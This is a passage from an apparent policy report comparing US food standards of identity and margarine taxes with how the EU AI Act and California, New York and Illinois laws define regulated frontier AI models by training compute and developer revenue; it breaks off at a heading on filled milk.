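# Lessons from legal standards of identity for defining regulated classes of AI models

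## What food standards of identity and AI model definitions are

A standard of identity is a binding rule that states what a food must contain, and sometimes how a firm must make it, before anyone may sell it under a given name. The United States has had one for jam since 1940. The original rule, as the 10th Circuit restated it in *United States v. 62 Cases, More or Less* (1950), required at least 45 parts by weight of fruit to each 55 parts of sugar or another approved sweetener. A manufacturer whose product had less fruit than that could not sell it simply as jam, even if it was wholesome and the label listed its contents accurately.

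Legislatures are now attempting something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Their laws place duties on the makers of "frontier" or "general-purpose" models, so the laws must specify which models those are, often by using a number. They do this with a class definition, which is the statutory or regulatory text that determines which products or models a rule covers. The jam rule is also a class definition, and it has been in use for more than eighty years.

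### The jam rule and section 401

The jam rule covers more than its well-known ratio of fruit to sweetener. *Requirements for Specific Standardized Fruit Butters, Jellies, Preserves, and Related Products* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets that ratio for the mixture before cooking. The minimum is 47 parts fruit to 55 parts sweetener by weight for a first group of fruits that includes strawberries, blueberries and cherries. It is 45 to 55 for a second group that includes peaches, figs and apricots, and for mixtures of the two groups. Rhubarb and tomatoes count as fruit. The fruit's weight excludes added water and sugar, and only the sweetener's solids count. The finished jam must contain at least 65 percent soluble solids (chiefly dissolved sugar), measured by a named laboratory method. The rule also lists permitted extras such as pectin, a gelling agent, and prescribes the product's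 name, including the order in which a mixed jam's fruits are listed.

Even a definition of jam needs a list of permitted ingredients, a quantity, a way to measure that quantity, and a name that products can use if they meet the standard. The 2011 text also mistakenly refers readers to the paragraph on soluble solids for the sweetener's weight, instead of the paragraph before it.

Cookbooks more than two hundred years old already agreed that jelly should be about half fruit or juice and half sugar, according to *Food Standards Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, part of a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now writes the standards. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a Joint Committee on Definitions and Standards adopted 45 pounds of fruit to 55 of sugar as a guide to enforcement, as the FDA's *Advisory Food Standards under the 1906 Act* recounts. The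 guide had no legal force, and the government lost court cases in 1927 and 1931 against Bred-Spred, a product with about 20 percent fruit that looked like jam but was not called jam. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Issues Associated with FDA Standards of Identity* (2016), the House report on the bill that became the 1938 act cited the government's trouble with such products and criticized the old law for lacking authoritative definitions.

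Congress authorized these standards in section 401 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The United States Code's *Definitions and standards for food* (1998) requires the responsible secretary (today the Secretary of Health and Human Services) to set a standard whenever the secretary judges that doing so will "promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers". The standard must be reasonable and, so far as practicable, apply to the food under its common or usual name. Safety is not part of the test, which is meant to ensure that a shopper who asks for jam gets what people ordinarily mean by jam.

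The section provides for three kinds of standard:

- A standard of identity fixes what the food is.
- A standard of quality fixes how good a specimen it must be. For canned fruit and vegetables, the secretary must allow for differences between varieties.
- A standard of fill of container fixes how full the package must be, with allowance for natural shrinkage and packing material.

A food that misses its standard of identity may not use the name, but a food that misses only a quality standard may. Under a 1930 forerunner of the act, which covered quality and fill in canned goods, substandard canned peas could stay on sale with a label that read in part "low quality but not illegal". In section 401, Congress also ruled out standards of identity for butter and for most fresh or dried fruits and vegetables. For the exceptions, such as avocados and melons, a standard may cover only maturity and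 the effects of freezing.

Section 401 provides only for definitions. The penalty comes from the rule on misbranding, the offence of selling a food under a false, misleading or unearned label or name. Under section 403(g) of the same act, a food is misbranded if it "purports to be" a food with a standard of identity, or if its seller presents it as one, unless it conforms to that standard and its label bears the prescribed name. The agency sets the recipe for a name by regulation, after public comment and, if objectors demand one, a hearing. If a firm then sells a product as that food but departs from the recipe, the government can send the firm a warning letter, or seize the goods and ask a federal court to condemn them. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts generally do not require evidence that the product deceived any consumer.

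A breakfast cereal shows how strict this can be. The U.S. Supreme Court's *62 Cases More or Less Each Containing Six Jars of Jam* (1951) summarises an earlier case about farina, a milled wheat product. One standard covered plain farina and another covered enriched farina, which had to contain certain added nutrients and could also contain vitamin D. The Quaker Oats Company sold farina with vitamin D added. The vitamin disqualified the cereal as plain farina, and it lacked some of the ingredients that enriched farina required. Nobody disputed that it was wholesome and accurately labelled. The Court upheld the standards anyway, and the product could not lawfully go on sale as it stood. (The jam rule proved leakier: in the 1951 case itself, the Court let a low-fruit product stay on the market as "imitation jam".)

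The programme grew quickly after the first standards, for tomato products, in 1939. Jams and jellies came next, and by 1957 there were standards for many varieties of chocolate, flour, macaroni, cheese, canned fruit and margarine, among other foods. According to the FDA's *Standards of Identity for Food*, the agency has established more than 250 standards since 1939. It is revoking, or proposing to revoke, 52 that it considers obsolete and unnecessary.

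### Models, training and the FLOP count

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) proposes that an AI model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model, though another company may build the system.

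Training sets a model's parameters. For a language model, the developer splits a huge quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune most models, which means training them further to change their behaviour or abilities. Anyone else who has the parameters can also fine-tune the model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains much of the older one's ability at lower cost.

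Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total doesn't depend on speed, so a developer who doubles the number of chips may finish sooner without changing it.

Developers and researchers often estimate this total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

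*OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single biological cells that uses the same accounting, derives the 6. As an example passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, takes about twice as many, 4 FLOP per parameter, because it has to compute corrections for the intermediate results as well as for the parameters. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for each example, and for a language model each token counts as one example.

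For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations that mark a frontier model in US state laws.

The result is approximate because the multiplier varies. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6 as a baseline. For the model above, that range produces estimates from 5.25 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The choice of multiplier could therefore decide whether a law applies to a model close to a legal threshold, though it makes no difference for a model far from one.

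The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) counts only these active parameters, and the formula's results stayed close to a fuller count at every level of sparsity tested. A mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters might use 70 billion for each token. If it were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the dense model, the formula would give the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, though the model is ten times the size.

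A law that counts only the first stage of training can reach a different compute total for the same model than a law that counts every stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates each stage separately. Fine-tuning on written examples follows the usual formula, with tokens counted again on every pass through the data. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours the ones that score well, takes more computation per token. Each generated token requires roughly 10 operations per parameter: 2 for the forward pass that generates it, 2 for running a reference model over it, and 6 for ordinary training.

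### Why a law needs a class definition

A regulator cannot enforce a duty without knowing who owes it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates the question of what a law regulates from whom, where and when it regulates. It focuses on the "what" and draws six requirements for a definition from EU law, US law and good legislative practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering things the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing things it should cover. It must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change.

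The US vagueness doctrine, which Schuett traces to the constitutional guarantee of due process, forbids statutes so unclear that ordinary people have to guess at their meaning. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty.

Existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" clearly meet only one of these requirements, flexibility. Schuett finds them vague and far too broad, since many include game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some are also too narrow. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians is not covered. Schuett advises lawmakers not to use the term when defining a law's scope, and instead to name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that create the risk.

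The jam rule has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A manufacturer with a scale and a recipe can tell whether a batch meets it, but the farina case shows how easily a fixed recipe excludes a harmless variation. A training-compute threshold is an attempt to get some of the same precision for AI. Like the fruit ratio, it measures what went into the product and doesn't directly measure what came out.

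Loose terms also leave it unclear who must comply. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic papers. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some double-counting, and found that legal texts sometimes define a subtype such as "general-purpose AI model" without first defining "model". They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because the components built around the model had led it to produce the material. A different boundary between system and model might have made a different company liable.

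No published work appears to compare food standards of identity directly with legal definitions of AI models, so this section draws on separate literatures about food standards and the scope of AI law. In both fields, a government defines a manufactured product by something measurable, and firms that dislike the result can change the product or what they call it. But jam had a name and a rough recipe in household kitchens long before it had a regulation, and the regulation could build on both, while "frontier model" has no such history. A shopper who finds mostly pectin in a jar of jam has a fair complaint, but few buyers would feel cheated to learn that the model behind their software was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations rather than 10^26.

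## How current AI laws define the models they regulate

California, New York and Illinois define the models they regulate almost entirely by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The European Union has two lower thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25, but under its AI Act these are evidence of how general or how capable a model is, and neither is decisive by itself.

### Two classes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a broad class of models and a narrower class within it. The broad class is the general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether people download the model or use it over the internet. It mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning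 from raw data without human-added labels), but only as a typical case. Models used only for research, development or prototyping are excluded until they go on the market.

That wording contains no number, and a company could argue at length over whether its model's generality was "significant". In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an "indicative criterion", under which a model probably belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission based the figure on the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. This is roughly right, since at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

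The Commission accepts that its criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech may meet both parts of the criterion and still not count as a general-purpose AI model, because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may count if it is general enough. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will apply the wording of Article 3(63).

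The inner class is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its providers owe additional duties. (A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.) Article 51 offers two ways in:

- The model has "high impact capabilities", as shown by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
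- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

A general-purpose AI model can enter the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. The second is by a Commission decision that takes into account seven criteria listed in an annex. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the list mixes technical inputs, such as parameter count and dataset size, with test results and the number of users. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore enter the class because it performs exceptionally well or because many businesses depend on it.

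Article 51 counts the cumulative compute used for training. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles, describes this total broadly, including compute used for initial training, fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model), if the developer does these things to improve the model before release. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, so counting it could push a model over the threshold.

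### The 10^26 line in three states

The state laws build their definitions in layers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is also a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the total includes integer operations, which are calculations on whole numbers, a developer cannot reduce it by switching number formats.

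A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Including intention covers developers whose models are still in training and have not yet passed that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to qualify for lighter treatment by placing a model in a small subsidiary.

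SB 53 also specifies which later training counts. The total covers the first training run plus any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an earlier foundation model. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's first stage of training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have made it one. The provision does not define "material" and, unlike the EU recital, does not mention synthetic data.

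New York adopted almost the same text as California, but only after amending its original law. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Under the original act, according to a summary on JD Supra, a company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The amendment replaced this spending test with a revenue test that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to California's. It also removed a clause on distilled models. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

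The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that made the amendment, has limits that California's definitions lack. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. Its definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a firm that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model would not be a frontier developer either.

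Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of it to the California and New York laws. The Illinois law, too, takes effect on January 1, 2027, though its requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits begin a year later. It repeats the 10^26 figure, the rule on later training and the $500 million line. It has no exemption for universities, although its definition of "person" excludes government bodies, as New York's does. It also drops the phrase about what a developer "intends to use" and defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A company with a training run in progress could therefore argue that it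 has not yet used that much computing power.

None of the three laws requires a test of what a model can do before placing it in the class. The state defines the class by compute, and large frontier developers then set capability thresholds within it. Each developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

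The revenue threshold probably affects companies more than the compute threshold does. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish the framework and summarise their risk assessments. In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers face the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and $50 million in revenue could train a model at ten times the compute threshold and still not face those fines. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not count as a large frontier developer until the following January.

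California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Their changes included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). But they acknowledged in the bill's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

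Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models trained with more than 10^26 operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that each of the three states' laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which covers every major developer in the world.

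| Law and class | Criterion | Number | Alternative route in | Exclusions | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Indicative only: more than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Generality shown in some other way, even below 10^23 | Research, development and prototyping before the model is on the market | Providers that place the model on the EU market, wherever they are based |
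| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities | Rebuttable presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation of capabilities below 10^25, or a Commission decision | As above | The same providers, with additional duties |
| California SB 53: frontier model | Foundation model, plus training compute | More than 10^26 operations | None | None in the definitions | Whoever trains the model or starts to; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
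| New York RAISE Act, as amended: frontier model | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations | None | Academic research at New York colleges and universities; Empire AI; government bodies | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315: frontier model | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations | None | Government bodies | As in California; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |

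A single model can have a different status under each law. The earlier example, a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is almost certainly a general-purpose model in the EU, but the presumption of systemic risk does not apply to it. The developer would have to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens to trigger that presumption, and on about 238 trillion to make it a frontier model in California.

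The definitions underlying the numerical threshold also have flaws. California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", which blurs the distinction between a model and the product built around it. Illinois defines "artificial intelligence" and "foundation model" but not "artificial intelligence model", a term its definition of a foundation model relies on. Sun and colleagues found the same gap in other legal texts. The New York and Illinois laws also penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but neither law defines that phrase. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. The mistake is as easy to recognise as the wrong cross-reference in the jam rule, but this one affects a provision that imposes a penalty.

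### Where the number came from

The 10^26 figure entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models" and defined that term twice.

The first definition described the models it covered by several features, and a model had to have all of them. It had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading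 human control by deception. A model that met these conditions was covered even if it was released with safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help designing a pathogen.

A company would have struggled to apply this definition with confidence, so the order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until it did, a second definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains the general threshold by noting that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model at 10^26 would clearly go beyond what was known.

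The states adopted the order's placeholder threshold but not its biological clause. The order would have required a company to report a model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations, but that is a hundredth of the compute needed to fall under the state laws. Even if the model were trained with 10^27 operations, its developer could argue that it is not a foundation model because DNA is not a "broad data set." Yet all three states list expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks they want to prevent.

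SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, passed the California legislature in 2024, between the order and SB 53. Its drafters changed the definition of a "covered model" several times. The version that the state Senate approved in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

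Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an intermediate draft that replaced the performance test with a cost floor. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The draft also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version added a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar amounts.

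Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets no minimum training cost but still provides no way for a small model to be covered.

### Either test or both tests

Replacing the performance test with the cost floor reversed the effect of the supplementary test. The May draft joined its tests with "or", so an additional test could only add models to the class, whereas the final bill joined them with "and", so an additional test could only remove models.

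In 2024 the swap made little practical difference, since training a model with more than 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. The two versions would have come to cover different models as the technology changed.

Suppose that better methods later allowed developers to match the 2024 performance with a quarter of the compute. Under the May draft, the effective line would fall from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Now suppose that the price of compute also fell. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs exactly $100 million. At 25 cents the same run costs $25 million, and a developer would not reach the $100 million floor until 4 × 10^26 operations. In general, with a price of *p* dollars per operation, the final bill covered a newly trained model only if

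training compute > the larger of 10^26 and 100,000,000 / *p*

Under these assumptions, the effective threshold in the final bill would be 16 times higher than the one in the May draft. The May draft would have become stricter as methods improved, and the final bill looser as computing became cheaper, without legislators voting on either change.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the two versions as guarding against opposite errors. The performance test guarded against missing capable models that used little compute, and the cost floor guarded against including cheap models once large training runs became common. Both worries are reasonable, and the choice depends on which error a legislature would rather risk. The performance test was also much vaguer, because a developer had to predict how its model would compare with a hypothetical 2024 model.

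Whether a definition joins its tests with "and" or "or" also affects how easy it is to enforce. With "or", a regulator has to prove only that a model meets one test, but with "and" it must prove that the model meets them all, and a company can escape regulation by rebutting any one. This further weakened the bill's cost floor, because developers could make their own reasonable assessment of their costs.

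Current laws differ in whether a model must meet every criterion or only one. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations can still enter the EU's systemic-risk class through its capabilities or by a Commission decision. The state laws cover only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in revenue. A drafter who copied the EU's compute presumption but left out the Commission's power to designate models would define a narrower class than the EU does, even with the same threshold.

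The revenue test narrows the regulated class less than SB 1047's cost floor would have. A model below the cost floor would have fallen outside the class, and its developer would have had no duties for it. A developer below the revenue line still has a frontier model and must still meet the lighter duties. But the revenue test misses laboratories that spend investors' money before they earn revenue, which the cost floor would have covered.

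### The federal proposals

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a definition of a frontier model, though it has three serious proposals before it.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft from June 2026. According to ArcaMax, a news syndicator, that draft defined large frontier developers as the states do, by gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin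 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte describes the bill's targets as "the largest developers and most advanced models", and the duties vary with the size of the developer. That implies a cumulative design like the states', with one test for the model and another for the company. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the June draft's $500 million figure may no longer apply.

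*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go further than the others in requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

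Errors in the class definition matter more in a licensing law than in a disclosure law. If California's definition is slightly wrong, a company publishes an unnecessary report or fails to publish a useful one. Under the MONITOR Act, the same error would decide whether the company could release its model without permission. Developers would also need to know before release, and preferably before paying for training, whether the law covered their model.

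Crowell & Moring note that a Trump administration order on a voluntary regime for "frontier models" contains no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws, so a federal definition could apply alongside the states' 10^26 rule, and a developer might have to check the same model against both.

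## Deciding whether the definition protects a name or triggers a duty

A manufacturer usually wants its product to count as jam, because shoppers look for that word and pay for it. A developer rarely gains anything when a statute counts its product as a frontier model, because it then has to file reports and publish plans, and may face fines. A standard of identity therefore mostly has to stop unqualified products from using a name, while a frontier-model definition mostly has to stop developers from avoiding these duties. Drafters should decide which purpose a definition serves before choosing its wording or numerical threshold.

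### Which way firms push

When a definition protects a name, the usual cheat is to sell something inferior under it. Forte (1966), in *The Food and Drug Administration and the Economic Adulteration of Foods*, gives old examples such as watered milk, coffee stretched with chicory, and maple syrup cut with cane sugar. Each seller kept the valuable word and saved on the ingredient behind it. (The makers of Bred-Spred gave up the word and kept the look of jam, which is a different problem.)

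When a definition triggers a duty, a firm near the boundary saves money by leaving the class. It can change the product, for instance by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or keep the product as it is and argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

A few AI firms may still want their models to fall within a regulated class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that a provider whose model poses no systemic risk may volunteer for the commitments that apply to models with systemic risk. They also promise "increased trust" to providers that sign an approved code of practice. In ordinary use, "frontier" is also a compliment. SB 53 doesn't reserve the word for models that meet its definition, so a company could advertise a frontier model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations while telling California that it has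 none.

Whether companies want to fall inside or outside a definition affects how a drafter should treat doubtful cases. If the definition protects a name, a doubtful product should stay out until its maker shows that it belongs. The maker has the recipe and a strong reason to produce it, and a wrongly excluded product usually just carries a less attractive label. If the definition triggers a duty, the developer has the records but also a reason not to disclose them. It is then better to presume that a doubtful model is in the class and let the developer prove otherwise, as the EU does for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

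That default suits a duty to file a report better than it suits a ban, where wrongly including a harmless product does far more harm. Courts may not adopt the default on their own. Forte found them "understandably reluctant" to impose criminal penalties on people who could not tell in advance whether their conduct was illegal. A legislature that wants doubtful models to be covered has to write that into the text.

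Competitors are also better placed to help enforce a definition that protects a name than one that triggers a duty. According to the FDA's *Food Standards and the 1906 Act*, states adopted the earliest American food standards to protect local products, such as pure Vermont maple syrup, from deceptive imitations. An honest syrup maker loses sales to fakes, and can buy a bottle and send it to a chemist. A developer that must comply with a frontier-model law has a similar grievance against a competitor that has avoided it, but can't inspect the competitor's training records. Customers have little reason to complain. A regulator enforcing a duty will therefore need informants other than competitors and customers. The EU's panel of scientific experts, which can alert the Commission to a model, is one attempt to provide them.

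### The margarine taxes

American food law also has definitions that trigger duties. Forte lists federal statutes that banned particular foods and others that taxed foods such as margarine, reprocessed butter and "filled" cheese. Margarine has the best-documented history, and its sellers spent decades finding ways to keep their products out of the most heavily taxed class.

The first complaints about margarine were about the name it was sold under. In *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the Department of Agriculture, Dewees (1939) quotes a member of Pennsylvania's agriculture board who had no objection to margarine, even at a higher price than butter, as long as its makers did not "sell their goods under our name, and as our product". By May 1886, 24 states had passed margarine laws. Seventeen punished passing margarine off as butter, and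 seven tried to exclude it altogether.

In August 1886, Congress passed a statute that defined butter and taxed "oleomargarine", the legal term for margarine. Manufacturers paid 2 cents a pound plus a flat $600 a year, while wholesalers paid $480 a year and retailers $48. The National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015) adds that manufacturers had to pack margarine in new wooden containers of at least ten pounds, and faced a $50 fine for leaving off the official notice. Because the rate was the same for all domestic margarine, manufacturers could not lower their tax by changing the colour or the fats.

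An amendment of May 1902 created that opportunity. It cut the tax to a quarter of a cent per pound for margarine "free from artificial coloration that causes it to look like butter" and raised it to 10 cents, 40 times as much, for the rest. It also cut the annual fees for dealers who sold only the uncoloured kind, to $200 for wholesalers and $6 for retailers. A House bill printed in the Congressional Record (1901) had included both tax rates but applied the higher one to margarine "colored in imitation of butter". The 1902 law instead made the tax depend on whether the colour was artificial.

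Manufacturers found two legal ways to give customers yellow margarine taxed at the rate for white margarine. One was to let customers colour it themselves, using a capsule of yellow dye that came with each pound, according to the Science History Institute. The tax authorities accepted this, and by the 1930s their regulations allowed colouring instructions on the carton, provided the carton also listed who could follow them without owing tax. Families, government institutions and cooperative clubs could colour margarine for their own tables. A restaurant that coloured it for paying customers would have legally become a margarine manufacturer, liable for taxes of $600 a year and 10 cents a pound.

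The other way was to use fats that were already yellow. Manufacturers argued that the colour of palm oil, for example, was not "artificial". In 1911 the Bureau of Internal Revenue, which collected the tax, reported that over the previous two years manufacturers had begun using naturally yellow oils, such as peanut, soybean and mustard oil, as ordinary ingredients. It blamed defects in the statutes as the courts had construed them. The Bureau had recorded almost 2,000 violations that year and wanted Congress to return to a single rate. It calculated that a flat tax of 2 cents a pound would have raised about $1.8 million more than the two rates did.

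Congress kept the two rates and didn't change the wording until March 1931. The higher tax then applied to margarine "which is yellow in color", whatever the source of the colour. The law defined yellow, so an inspector could judge the product by its colour without asking how it was made. The amendment didn't affect margarine sold with a dye capsule, which was still white when the tax fell due. AI laws have a similar weak point if a developer sells a model just under a threshold and its customers do the rest of the training.

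The two-rate tax also encouraged fraud. In 1919 the Bureau counted more than 4,000 violations. Most were failures to register and pay on time, but in the most flagrant cases people bought white margarine, coloured it and sold it as butter. These sellers both evaded the tax on yellow margarine and misused a protected name.

State taxes in the 1930s show how much a tax's effect depends on whether firms can avoid it at low cost. Fourteen states taxed margarine that contained any fat outside a list of American ones, mostly at 10 cents a pound. The taxes targeted imported coconut oil, which made up 75 percent of the fats in margarine in 1933. Manufacturers switched to cottonseed and soybean oil, partly because of a federal tax on coconut oil, and by 1937 all foreign vegetable oils supplied less than 30 percent of the fats. In the states with these taxes, the number of shops licensed to sell uncoloured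 margarine rose by about 60 percent between 1927–28 and 1936–37. Dewees found that only North Carolina had collected any money from its tax, and it had collected less than three dollars.

Other states taxed all margarine, so producers could not avoid the tax by changing the recipe. Where that tax was 10 cents a pound, the number of licensed shops fell by 91 percent. Dewees warns that licence counts are only a rough guide to sales, but the contrast is too large for that imprecision to explain. A law that empties its regulated class succeeds if the legislature wanted to move an industry off a particular ingredient, but fails if it wanted revenue or information about the products in the class. Frontier-model laws are mostly meant to gather information, so their drafters should worry about developers leaving the class through changes that keep a model about as capable as before.

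The margarine taxes lasted a long time partly because courts would not question their purpose. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld the 1902 amendment as a valid use of the taxing power, however oppressive its effects might be. Congress eventually repealed the taxes, which CBS News credits to a lobbying campaign and to butter rationing in the Second World War, which had accustomed millions of people to margarine. By then, MNopedia notes, manufacturers were making much of it from vegetable oil. President Truman signed the repeal on March 16, 1950, 64 years after the first federal tax. American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2025) calls the tax a fair trade regulation that had degenerated into "simple protectionism".

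### Filled milk

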